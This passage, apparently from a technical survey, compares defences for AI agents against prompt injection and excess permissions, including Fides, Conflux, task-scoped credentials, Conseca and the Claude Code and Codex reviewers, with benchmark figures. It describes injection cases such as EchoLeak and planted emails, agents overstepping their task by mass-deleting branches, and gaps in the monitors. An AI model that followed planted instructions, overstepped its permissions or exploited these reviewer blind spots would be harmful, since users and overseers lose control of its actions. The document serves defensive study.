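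If the agent reads the emails directly, its context becomes untrusted. The trusted-action rule blocks both the attacker's request and the summary. The permitted-flow rule also blocks the attacker's request, unless the attacker was already a reader of the top email. It allows the summary only if the manager received every email the summary draws on, and the manager probably didn't receive the attacker's. An outsider could therefore block the summary just by emailing the user about Project X.

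With the emails stored in variables, the agent asks the second model for a summary and sends the result to the manager without reading it. It decided to send the summary based only on the user's request, so the call passes the trusted-action rule. The call fails the permitted-flow rule, but Costa and colleagues require emails to pass only one of the two. They reason that if a trusted context led to the message, the user presumably meant to share the information. Payments and password changes, however, always need a trusted context, and adding people to a calendar event has to pass both rules.

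The attacker can still influence the summary, for example by getting the second model to return an empty one, but can't change who receives it. The same rules would have stopped EchoLeak if the host had checked every route by which data could leave the assistant.

Like CaMeL's tags, the labels can miss a secret that leaks through the agent's choices, such as which tool it calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

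### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues ran Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21. Those attacks still succeeded because the agent sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. When Fides also enforced its rules, no attack succeeded.

Two choices made this result easier to achieve. The testers labelled a field as untrusted if some attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also left out attacks that change only the text of the agent's answer, such as one that makes it recommend a particular hotel, because Fides isn't designed to stop those.

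Agents completed far fewer tasks under enforcement, even without attacks. The figures below are for OpenAI's o1, which handled variables better than GPT-4o. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Steps depend on content | Completed, no defence | Completed, rules on, nothing hidden | Completed, Fides with rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
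| Mail, calendar and files | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Fides lowers the agent's score most in banking and Slack, where the agent most often has to read something before it knows what to do. In Slack, applying the rules to an ordinary agent lowered its score by 70 percentage points, and hiding data in variables recovered about half of that. Costa and colleagues examined the failures with GPT-4o and found that most were refusals the rules were meant to produce. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

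Hiding data can also lead to worse decisions. One user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were in variables that the agent never opened. It decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed this because the agent's context was still trusted.

These figures count every refusal as a failed task, a practice that Kolluri and colleagues dispute. In their own tests, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the agent asks a person instead. They also built Prudentia, a version of Fides in which the model knows the labels and the rules and can plan around them. Before opening a variable, it has to explain why and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It then decides whether to ask the user to vouch for the data. The results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo were as follows:

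| Agent | Tasks completed with no human input | Tasks completed with unlimited human input | Times a person had to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The last column is a total over all completed tasks, averaged over five runs. Prudentia's advantage depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without human input, compared with 50.3% for Fides, and needed a person three times as often. It also uses far more text. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that an average banking task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 US cents with Prudentia and 0.4 cents with labels and rules alone.

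They counted approvals in runs without attacks, and assumed that a person would approve every request in those runs and stop any call that an attack caused. The counts therefore measure how much reviewing people would have to do, not how well they would do it.

On WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But in the WASP tasks, the agent only has to comment on a post or upvote it, which it can do without reading anything a stranger wrote.

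Microsoft has since released Fides as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that one untrusted item in the context leaves the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it, and that data from a tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. This default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and Microsoft is asking developers whether to reverse it.

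Labels can also be wrong because they are coarse. An experimental GitHub feature from Microsoft and GitHub labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, so text that an employee pastes there from a website is labeled trusted too.

### Conflux: the permissions that everyone shares

Fides divides sources into trusted and untrusted, but a company may trust the same colleague to update a record and not to spend money. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, a paper from November, propose keeping the names instead. Conflux records everyone whose information has reached the agent, and allows an action only if each of them currently has permission to take it. It looks these permissions up in the access controls that the organisation already has. If *X* is the set of people who influenced the agent, and P(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* may take action *a*, then:

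Permitted(*X*) = { *a* : P(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *X* }

This is the intersection of everyone's permissions. Adding a person to *X* can remove actions but never add any. Suppose that Ava manages customer accounts, Ben is an engineer and Cara is a customer:

| Action | Ava | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a support ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update a customer record | Yes | Yes | No |
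| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No |

Ava asks the agent to copy the status of a repair from Ben's report into Cara's customer record. Before the agent reads the report, it may take all three actions. Afterwards *X* is {Ava, Ben}, so it can no longer issue refunds, but it can still update the record as Ava asked. If it then reads an email from Cara, it can only open tickets. An instruction in the email to issue a refund would have no effect, and Conflux wouldn't need to recognise it as an attack.

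Conflux would also block the refund if Ava now asked for it. The agent could have issued it before reading Ben's report and Cara's email, or left the reading to a separate run. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this choice of order exposure planning. Exposure planning doesn't help when the refund amount depends on what Cara wrote.

They argue that a defence needs to identify who wrote a document. Two people might write identical documents when only one of them may take the requested action. A defence that examines only the text has to treat both documents the same way, so it either allows a forbidden action or refuses a permitted one.

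### What the proof assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define privilege escalation as an action that at least one of the people who influenced it had no permission to take. They prove that Conflux never allows one if five conditions hold:

- every action with an outside effect passes through the check;
- the provenance records are accurate, which means that they name everyone who influenced the action;
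- the software applies the intersection rule correctly;
- the action that the host carries out is the one it checked, under permissions that are still current;
- the list of influencing people is complete enough to contain no unknown names, and isn't empty.

The proof is simple. If the records are accurate, they include everyone who actually influenced the action. The rule requires everyone in the records to have permission, so everyone who influenced the action has permission.

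Accurate provenance is the hardest condition to meet. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document, the records must still name the stranger, or the text will count as Ava's. Even a complete list of authors may not be enough. Suppose an attacker controls the server that delivers Ben's mail. Ben approves a change and then withdraws the approval, but the server delivers only the first message. The attacker has determined what the agent does even though Ben wrote every word it read. The records would also have to include whoever selects what reaches the model, and a search tool constantly makes such selections.

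The proof also has limits. Permission applies to a kind of action, not to an amount or a recipient. An employee who may issue refunds could plant an instruction for the agent to send one to a friend, and Conflux would allow it. The proof also excludes messages, which Conflux handles with separate rules on visibility and consent, so it wouldn't cover a leak like EchoLeak.

There is little evidence yet of how well Conflux works in practice. The agents in its AgentDojo runs only read data, so the runs couldn't show whether the rule stops harmful actions or how much useful work it prevents. The other tests searched small models of the defence for violations, or applied the rule to scripted cases without a language model.

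One set of 351 scripted cases shows how much accurate records matter. In 208 of them, the agent could do the work without privilege escalation. When the records listed everyone who might have written each document, an average of 8.6 names, Conflux wrongly refused 35 of the 208. When they listed only the real contributors, an average of 3.1 names, it refused none. Checking only the requester's permissions also allowed all 208, but let through all 48 cases that were open to abuse.

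The count of wrong refusals depends on the definition of privilege escalation. If Cara's complaint leads to a refund that Cara is owed, the refund is an escalation, because Cara has no permission to issue one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt wouldn't count refusing it as an error.

### Knowing the author without knowing the harm

The argument about identical documents also works in reverse, because a forged invoice can have the same recorded author as an honest one if a thief sends it from the supplier's own mailbox. Fides marks both invoices as untrusted. Conflux blocks payment of both because the supplier has no permission to make payments from the customer's account.

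This makes labels poor predictors of harm. Microsoft notes that outside text is in the context so that it can influence the model's output, and that this often does the user no harm. Suppose an assistant reads 200 outside emails a day and 1 in 10,000 contains an attack (both figures are invented). Over 50 days it would mark 10,000 emails as untrusted, of which on average one would be dangerous. The rule would limit the harm from that email without anyone having to identify it, but it would also prevent whatever work the other 9,999 would have led to.

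How much usefulness an agent loses to labels depends on its job. An agent that mostly summarises and forwards can leave untrusted text in variables and lose little. An agent that handles complaints, invoices or bug reports has to act on what outsiders write, so labels restrict it most on the tasks where it would be most useful.

Conflux has another difficulty, because access controls were designed to specify who may do something, not who may supply information for it, and in most organisations these are different people. Customers can't issue refunds, but their complaints are the usual reason for them. A junior accountant might draft a budget but can't approve it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a way for one person to delegate a permission to another for a limited purpose, which might help when the information comes from colleagues, but they haven't enabled it in the running system.

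Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier has checked it for injections. They warn that this could weaken the guarantee. An attack that fooled the classifier would gain all the permissions of trusted data, and the EchoLeak email got past a classifier of this kind.

Labels can also leave an agent with too many permissions. An agent that has read only its owner's instructions has a fully trusted context, so the trusted-action rule allows even a payment with an extra zero. Under Conflux, when *X* contains only Ava, an agent that she has asked to open a ticket may also issue refunds. Kolluri and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover a model that misreads its task or makes things up. Labels would also have provided little basis for restricting the agents in the 2026 incidents that involved no hostile input.

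Lists of readers can catch some of these mistakes, as they did with Marco, but the exception for trusted contexts removes much of that protection. A sample policy that Microsoft published for its Teams chat service first checks whether the context is trusted, and if it is, allows the message without checking who may read it. If the sales figures had come from a trusted internal file, and the agent had wrongly decided to post them in a channel that Marco reads, this policy would have allowed the post. The exception assumes that an agent in a trusted context does what its user wants. Whether it does depends on the model's competence and disposition, which the labels don't record.

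## Credentials granted by task: a measurement on 600 office tasks

Under Fides and Conflux, an agent that has read only its owner's instructions keeps permissions its task doesn't need. A task-based system withholds these permissions before the agent starts, so the agent can't misuse them, whether because of a hostile email, a mistake or an aim of the model's own.

It is hard to work out what access a task needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat any action beyond the minimum for the user's task as a breach, but concede that a defender often can't know this minimum in advance. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) proposed a way to estimate it and published 600 office tasks to test it on. In September, Noyan (2026) measured how much access the method could withhold and how many tasks this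 would disrupt, in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*.

### Fifteen permissions and three checks

The tasks come from TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments. Noyan had a language model write requests that TechCorp's employees might send to an agent, some of them with typos, or sent during an outage or the rush at the end of a quarter. The model saw the company's policy but not the list of permissions, so it couldn't phrase the requests to fit the list. In a second pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needs, typically two to four of these fifteen:

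| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Code | Read GitHub, open a pull request (a proposed code change), run code |
| Knowledge | Read Confluence (the internal wiki), read Jira (the issue tracker), write to Jira |
| Communication | Read Slack, write to Slack, read email, send email outside the company |
| Data | Read Salesforce (customer records), read the database, make web requests |
| Session | Read uploaded files, export files |

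Each permission corresponds to a credential, such as a Slack access token, that the host can issue or withhold. Noyan sorts the permissions into three risk tiers. By default, the system refuses the four permissions in Tier 1, which include reading the database and opening a pull request, and allows the three in Tier 3. The other eight are in Tier 2.

The agent receives a permission only if three checks agree:

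- The department's ceiling, a fixed list of everything that department's agents may ever hold, includes it.
- A classifier, which is a separate and much smaller language model, predicts from the user's request that the task needs it. The classifier must be more confident to grant a Tier 1 permission than a Tier 3 one.
- No prohibition removes it. Prohibitions are fixed rules against holding certain pairs of permissions together, such as reading the database and making web requests.

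The agent takes no part in the decision, so it can't invent reasons for needing more.

Companies already set a similar ceiling for employees by giving them access according to their role. Noyan argues that companies settled for roles because changing a person's credentials for every task would take too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a classifier can set the agent's permissions in a fraction of a second.

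Even the role ceilings were hard to get right. In the first version, 46 of the 600 tasks needed a permission outside their department's ceiling. For example, engineers, analysts and the security team receive email from outsiders, but only the departments that write to outsiders had permission to read it. Noyan widened some ceilings, changed the policy in other places and generated the tasks again, which left three mismatches. A real company could also correct its ceilings, but it couldn't rewrite its employees' requests to match the new policy.

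### Exposure, worked out for one task

Noyan gives each permission *p* a weight *w*(*p*) of 3, 2 or 1 for Tiers 1, 2 and 3. The severity-weighted exposure of a set of permissions *G* is the sum of their weights:

E(*G*) = Σ *w*(*p*) for every *p* in *G*

Holding all fifteen permissions gives 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a Confluence page. The task needs only permission to read Confluence. Noyan describes that permission as low-risk, so it counts as 1 towards exposure here. The engineering ceiling contains thirteen of the fifteen permissions and has an exposure of 26.

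| What the agent receives | Permissions | Exposure | Share of 31 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15 | 31 | 0% |
| The engineering ceiling | 13 | 26 | 16% |
| Only what the task needs | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| The same, plus reading the database by mistake | 2 | 4 | 87% |
| Nothing, because the classifier missed the one permission needed | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row gets the best score, although the agent can't do the task. The score improves with every permission withheld, including those the task needs, so it means little without a count of under-grants.

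### What each check removed

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100. The figures below are averages per test task.

| Permissions limited by | Permissions left | Exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Ceiling only | 11.45 | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 2.41 | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
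| Ceiling and classifier | 2.39 | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three checks | 2.39 | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

Comparing the system with an agent that holds every credential overstates the system's benefit, because many companies already limit access by role. With the ceiling already in place, adding the classifier removes 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

The ceiling changed the classifier's grants in only two of the 100 tasks, each time removing a permission that the task needed. This increased the share of exposure removed by 0.2 percentage points and the number of under-granted tasks by two. The ceiling is more useful as a limit on how much a faulty or manipulated classifier can grant.

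The classifier is RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters and took about fourteen minutes to train on one graphics processor. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a far larger general model that received six worked examples in its prompt. The two were practically equal on macro-F1, a score that penalizes both excess and missing permissions, with 0.881 for RoBERTa-large and 0.886 for Haiku.

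Noyan concludes that the classifier doesn't have to become more capable as agents do, because it classifies the user's request rather than the agent's behaviour. This is an advantage over monitors that have to interpret what a stronger model is doing. But people give more capable agents longer and vaguer jobs, and it is harder to predict from the request which credentials those jobs will need.

### A standard that no setting met

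Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block real work. The share of tasks denied a permission they needed had to be below 10%, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the fifteen permissions. No combination of classifier and confidence thresholds met both conditions.

| Classifier and setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision | Excess exposure per task |
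|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, recommended | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, strictest | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, loosest | 16% | 0.832 | 0.97 |
| Haiku, strictest | 22% | 0.895 | 0.67 |
| Haiku, standard | 11% | 0.842 | 1.12 |
| Haiku, loosest | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |

Excess exposure counts only the permissions a task didn't need. Haiku nearly met the limit on under-grants by granting far more than the tasks required. RoBERTa's 21% comes from only 100 test tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and every rate in that range fails the standard.

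Noyan replaced the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of what to allow, which reduced under-grants from 21% to 18% and raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940. The remaining under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no single change of this kind would remove many of them.

When a task is granted too little access, it either fails or the agent has to ask a person for more. At a large company, one request for every five tasks is enough to bring back careless approvals. Noyan also describes a mode that avoids these requests by giving the agent all the access its department's ceiling allows and only logging the calls the system would have refused. The logs could reveal an agent using tools its job doesn't require, but this mode doesn't limit the harm the agent can do.

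### The prohibitions with and without a classifier

Noyan wrote three prohibitions based on TechCorp's policy. Two bar an agent from making web requests if it can also read the database or uploaded files, and the third bars it from sending external email if it can read the database. The database rules exempt departments whose normal work needs the prohibited combination. Analysts, for example, fetch live data from the web to add to internal reports.

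The prohibitions removed no permissions at any of the RoBERTa classifier's six settings. The rules ban only pairs that a department's work shouldn't need, and a classifier that grants little beyond what the task needs rarely grants such a pair. The exemptions also prevented removals. Without them, the database rules removed seven permissions in the 100 test tasks, six of which the classifier had been right to grant, and under-grants rose from 23% to 28%.

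The prohibitions did take effect when used with a less careful classifier. At Haiku's loosest setting, they affected four tasks, three of which lost a permission they needed.

Noyan also measured the rules without any classifier, as if an attacker had got past it and the agent held every permission under its department's ceiling. The right-hand column shows the effect on ordinary tasks that the ceiling would have allowed.

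| Department | Exposure of the ceiling | After the prohibitions | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 9 of 150 |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 28 of 90 |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 20 of 90 |
| Customer Success | 21 | 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0 of 90 |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 | 16 | 0 of 60 |

In the first three departments, the agent can no longer make web requests, which lowers exposure by 11.5% to 13.6%. The rules block many tasks because they apply to the permissions the agent holds rather than the ones it uses. Every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so an analyst's agent loses web access even for a task that involves no uploaded file. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in the banned pair.

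Noyan therefore recommends enforcing the prohibitions while the agent works. An agent could hold both permissions, but once it had used one, the host would refuse the other. This would spare nearly all of the 57 tasks. Noyan hasn't tested this, because a test would need an agent that carries out the tasks, and the study only compared lists of permissions.

Noyan argues that the zero in the first test is no reason to drop the prohibitions, since a backup is useful only when something else has failed. That point is valid but limited. The second test is the fairer one for a backup, but it found a modest benefit in three departments and a substantial downside in two of them, so the case for the prohibitions depends largely on the untested version.

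### From exposure to harm

Exposure leaves out how likely each misuse is, so it doesn't measure expected harm. The weights reflect severity only roughly, and real dangers may not add up the way the weights do. Reading the database and making web requests together score 6, the same as any three Tier 2 permissions, but an agent with both could send the whole database to a stranger.

The choice of weights barely affects the main result. If every permission counted equally, the ceiling would remove 23.7% and the ceiling with the classifier 84.1%. The length of the list matters more. If TechCorp added ten Tier 2 tools that no test task needed and the classifier never granted, the starting exposure would be 51 instead of 31. The same 4.85 would remain and the agents would be just as dangerous, but the system would appear to remove 90.5%.

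A better classifier also couldn't remove most of the remaining exposure. Of the 4.85 points left per task, only 0.53 come from permissions the task didn't need. The rest come from permissions it did need, which an attacker can still misuse. For example, even a perfect classifier would let the invoice assistant read mail and make payments, so a forged invoice could still succeed.

The labels add some uncertainty. Noyan labelled 60 of the tasks again without seeing the model's answers. Agreement on individual permissions was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But 20 of the 60 tasks had at least one disagreement. Noyan reviewed these and found the human label at fault in ten, the model's in eight and neither in two. The model's labels differed from the corrected ones in 15% of tasks, mainly because the model left out a needed permission.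 If the other labels are about as accurate, they are too rough to show whether a classifier spoils fewer than 10% of tasks. Noyan also did the relabelling and the review alone.

All 600 requests are legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier performs under attack. Noyan expects it to grant too much if someone can alter the task description. An email that the agent opens later can't change the permissions, because the classifier has already decided. But users paste text from customers into their requests, and one agent may write the task for another. A dishonest employee can simply describe a task that requires the database.

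If an attacker controls the description, the system can grant at most the department's ceiling, minus any prohibited pair. Averaged over the test tasks, the ceiling alone removes 27.9% of exposure. This small reduction holds whatever the classifier does, but a much larger one depends on the classifier predicting the task's needs correctly. Once the system withholds a credential, though, the agent's cleverness or motives matter much less. Noyan claims that the agent then loses the most straightforward way to do harm. It may still find another, such as running code that opens a web connection itself.

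For some tasks, it also becomes clear which permissions are needed only as the work proceeds. An agent investigating an outage may start with a Jira ticket that leads it to inspect the code on GitHub, and then have to run that code to reproduce the fault. The classifier has only the original request. It can grant too little and interrupt the work, or grant everything such an investigation might need, which brings the agent's permissions back towards its department's ceiling. CaMeL's fixed plans have the same problem.

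A permission can also be too broad for any classifier to handle well. Permission to read the database covers both a count of last month's orders and a table of customers' personal details. That permission caused 25% of RoBERTa's over-grants at the recommended setting and 34% of the excess exposure. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier, and suggests separate ones for low- and high-sensitivity data. Someone would then have to decide which data is sensitive. When Noyan and the labelling model rated the sensitivity of the 60 tasks as low, medium or high, they agreed on only 60% of them.

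### Conseca: a policy written for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google design that makes finer distinctions. A language model writes a new policy for each request instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the policy sets conditions on the details of each tool call. Ordinary software then checks the agent's calls against the policy, so text that misleads the agent can't change the rules.

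In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy allows the agent to send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject. It forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, which Alice or an expert can check. In TechCorp's terms, the policy splits "send email" into a safe part and a dangerous part for this task.

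The model that writes the policy sees the request and some trusted context, such as the user's name, known email addresses and file names. It doesn't see the contents of emails, where an attacker could write instructions to it. The developer chooses which context to trust. A list of addresses lets the model limit the agent to Alice's team instead of the whole company, but someone could hide instructions in an address.

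Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 tasks with files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and averaging over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

To test for inappropriate actions, they planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that the right permission can depend on what the user asked for, but one planted email and 20 tasks are weak evidence of security.

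Conseca's policies can be wrong in more ways than a list of fifteen permissions. The rule about the word "urgent" would block a reply whose subject line lacks it, and an agent under an attacker's control could add the word. The prototype expresses its conditions as text patterns, which are easy to get slightly wrong. A pattern that looks for "@work.com" without requiring the address to end there also accepts "thief@work.com.example.net". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for the rules.

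Tsai and Bagdasarian name two fundamental limits. The policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that can't see the contents of emails can't predict what a request such as "do what my manager's email says" will require. Noyan's classifier has both problems. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Conseca's guarantees assume a trustworthy policy writer, and that Conseca checks each action separately, so a hijacked agent could reach a harmful result through a series of harmless-looking steps. Tsai and Bagdasarian themselves give the example of a flood of emails, each of which would be harmless on its own.

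### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to whole products. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as the language models inside agents, by their capabilities. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some of these are regulated products or safety components of them. The others have a use listed in the law's Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

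The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the law defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence for that purpose. This approach suits a program sold for screening job applicants better than a general-purpose agent, which might summarise the minutes of a meeting in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon. Only the user's request differs between those two tasks, while the agent and its provider's documents stay the same. Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose, so having a person review the ranking wouldn't change the classification.

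Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a whole system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The provider of an office agent would therefore have to either exclude those uses clearly in all its materials or follow the high-risk rules, even if the product mostly summarises minutes.

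Task-based permissions could help enforce such an exclusion, but TechCorp's fifteen permissions couldn't specify it, because ranking applicants and summarising minutes may both need only permission to read an uploaded file. A classifier would have to judge a request's purpose as well as the tools it requires.

The guidelines are a draft for consultation and wouldn't be binding, and the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Purpose is still the test, and an AI system now counts as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system meant solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't count. Agentic AI appears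 in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, under "other emerging AI technologies".

A company that buys an agent can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act if it changes the agent's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This clearly covers an employer that sets up a general agent to screen applicants. It is less clear whether the article applies when one employee asks the same agent to rank a folder of CVs one afternoon. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

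## Claude Code and Codex: permission decided action by action

Noyan's classifier and Conseca set an agent's permissions before it starts work. That is harder with a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's computer, because much of its work goes through a single tool, the shell. Permission to run shell commands covers both testing a program and deleting it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore check permission for individual actions. Users used to make these decisions, but in 2026 both companies began handing them to a second language model.

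### Why users stopped deciding

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without paying much attention, a pattern Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

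Many users also switched the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything.

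To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than developers at work because none of their own files were at risk, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

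### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is part of auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team plans in August. It lets low-risk actions through and reviews the rest:

| Action | Reviewed? |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | No |
| Commands that match a narrow rule the user has set | No |
| Editing files inside the project | No, because version control lets the user check the changes |
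| Other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere, starting another agent | Yes |

Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as the one for "python", because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

The review has two stages. The model first answers only yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length about anything it flagged. It compares the action with more than twenty rules against things like destroying data or sending it outside, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user said. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in.

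Anthropic tells the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete all that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this, because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The reviewer must also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

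Auto mode applies task scope to each action separately. It decides, for example, whether the user's words cover deleting particular branches, whereas Noyan's classifier would decide only once whether the job needs GitHub.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. A mistaken refusal therefore usually leads to just one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants such an action must run it themselves or leave auto mode.

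### Auto-review in Codex

Codex puts its agent in a sandbox, an enclosure that the operating environment enforces. By default the agent can read files, change those in approved folders and run commands there, but it can't reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees only requests to go beyond these limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

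The sandbox limits harm even when nobody recognises an action as dangerous. But an action the reviewer approves as an exception runs outside the sandbox, so its safety depends on the reviewer's prediction. OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox slightly for common safe work instead of having the reviewer keep approving the same requests. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox, limits network access to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

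Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one refused action. The reviewer considers the user's approval when it reviews the retry, but can still refuse if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### What the reviewer may read

In these systems, the source of a text affects whether the reviewer sees it. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, because they may contain a stranger's instructions. An attacker who misleads the agent can still influence which action it proposes, but can't address the reviewer directly. A separate filter scans tool outputs for injections and, if it finds one, adds a warning to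 the agent's context.

This protection means the reviewer lacks some useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic accepted this loss, and in its tests the reviewer caught fewer overreaching actions when it read everything. Newer versions give the reviewer a few facts that software looks up independently, such as whether code is being sent to a public destination.

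Codex's reviewer also reads tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up itself. This lets it find out who owns job abc123, but it also means the reviewer reads text written by outsiders.

Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection for Anthropic, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the models, and we can't tell from the test which reviewer has the better input. The attackers also prepared their attacks on an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated auto-review after the test.

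### The error rates applied to 1,000 actions

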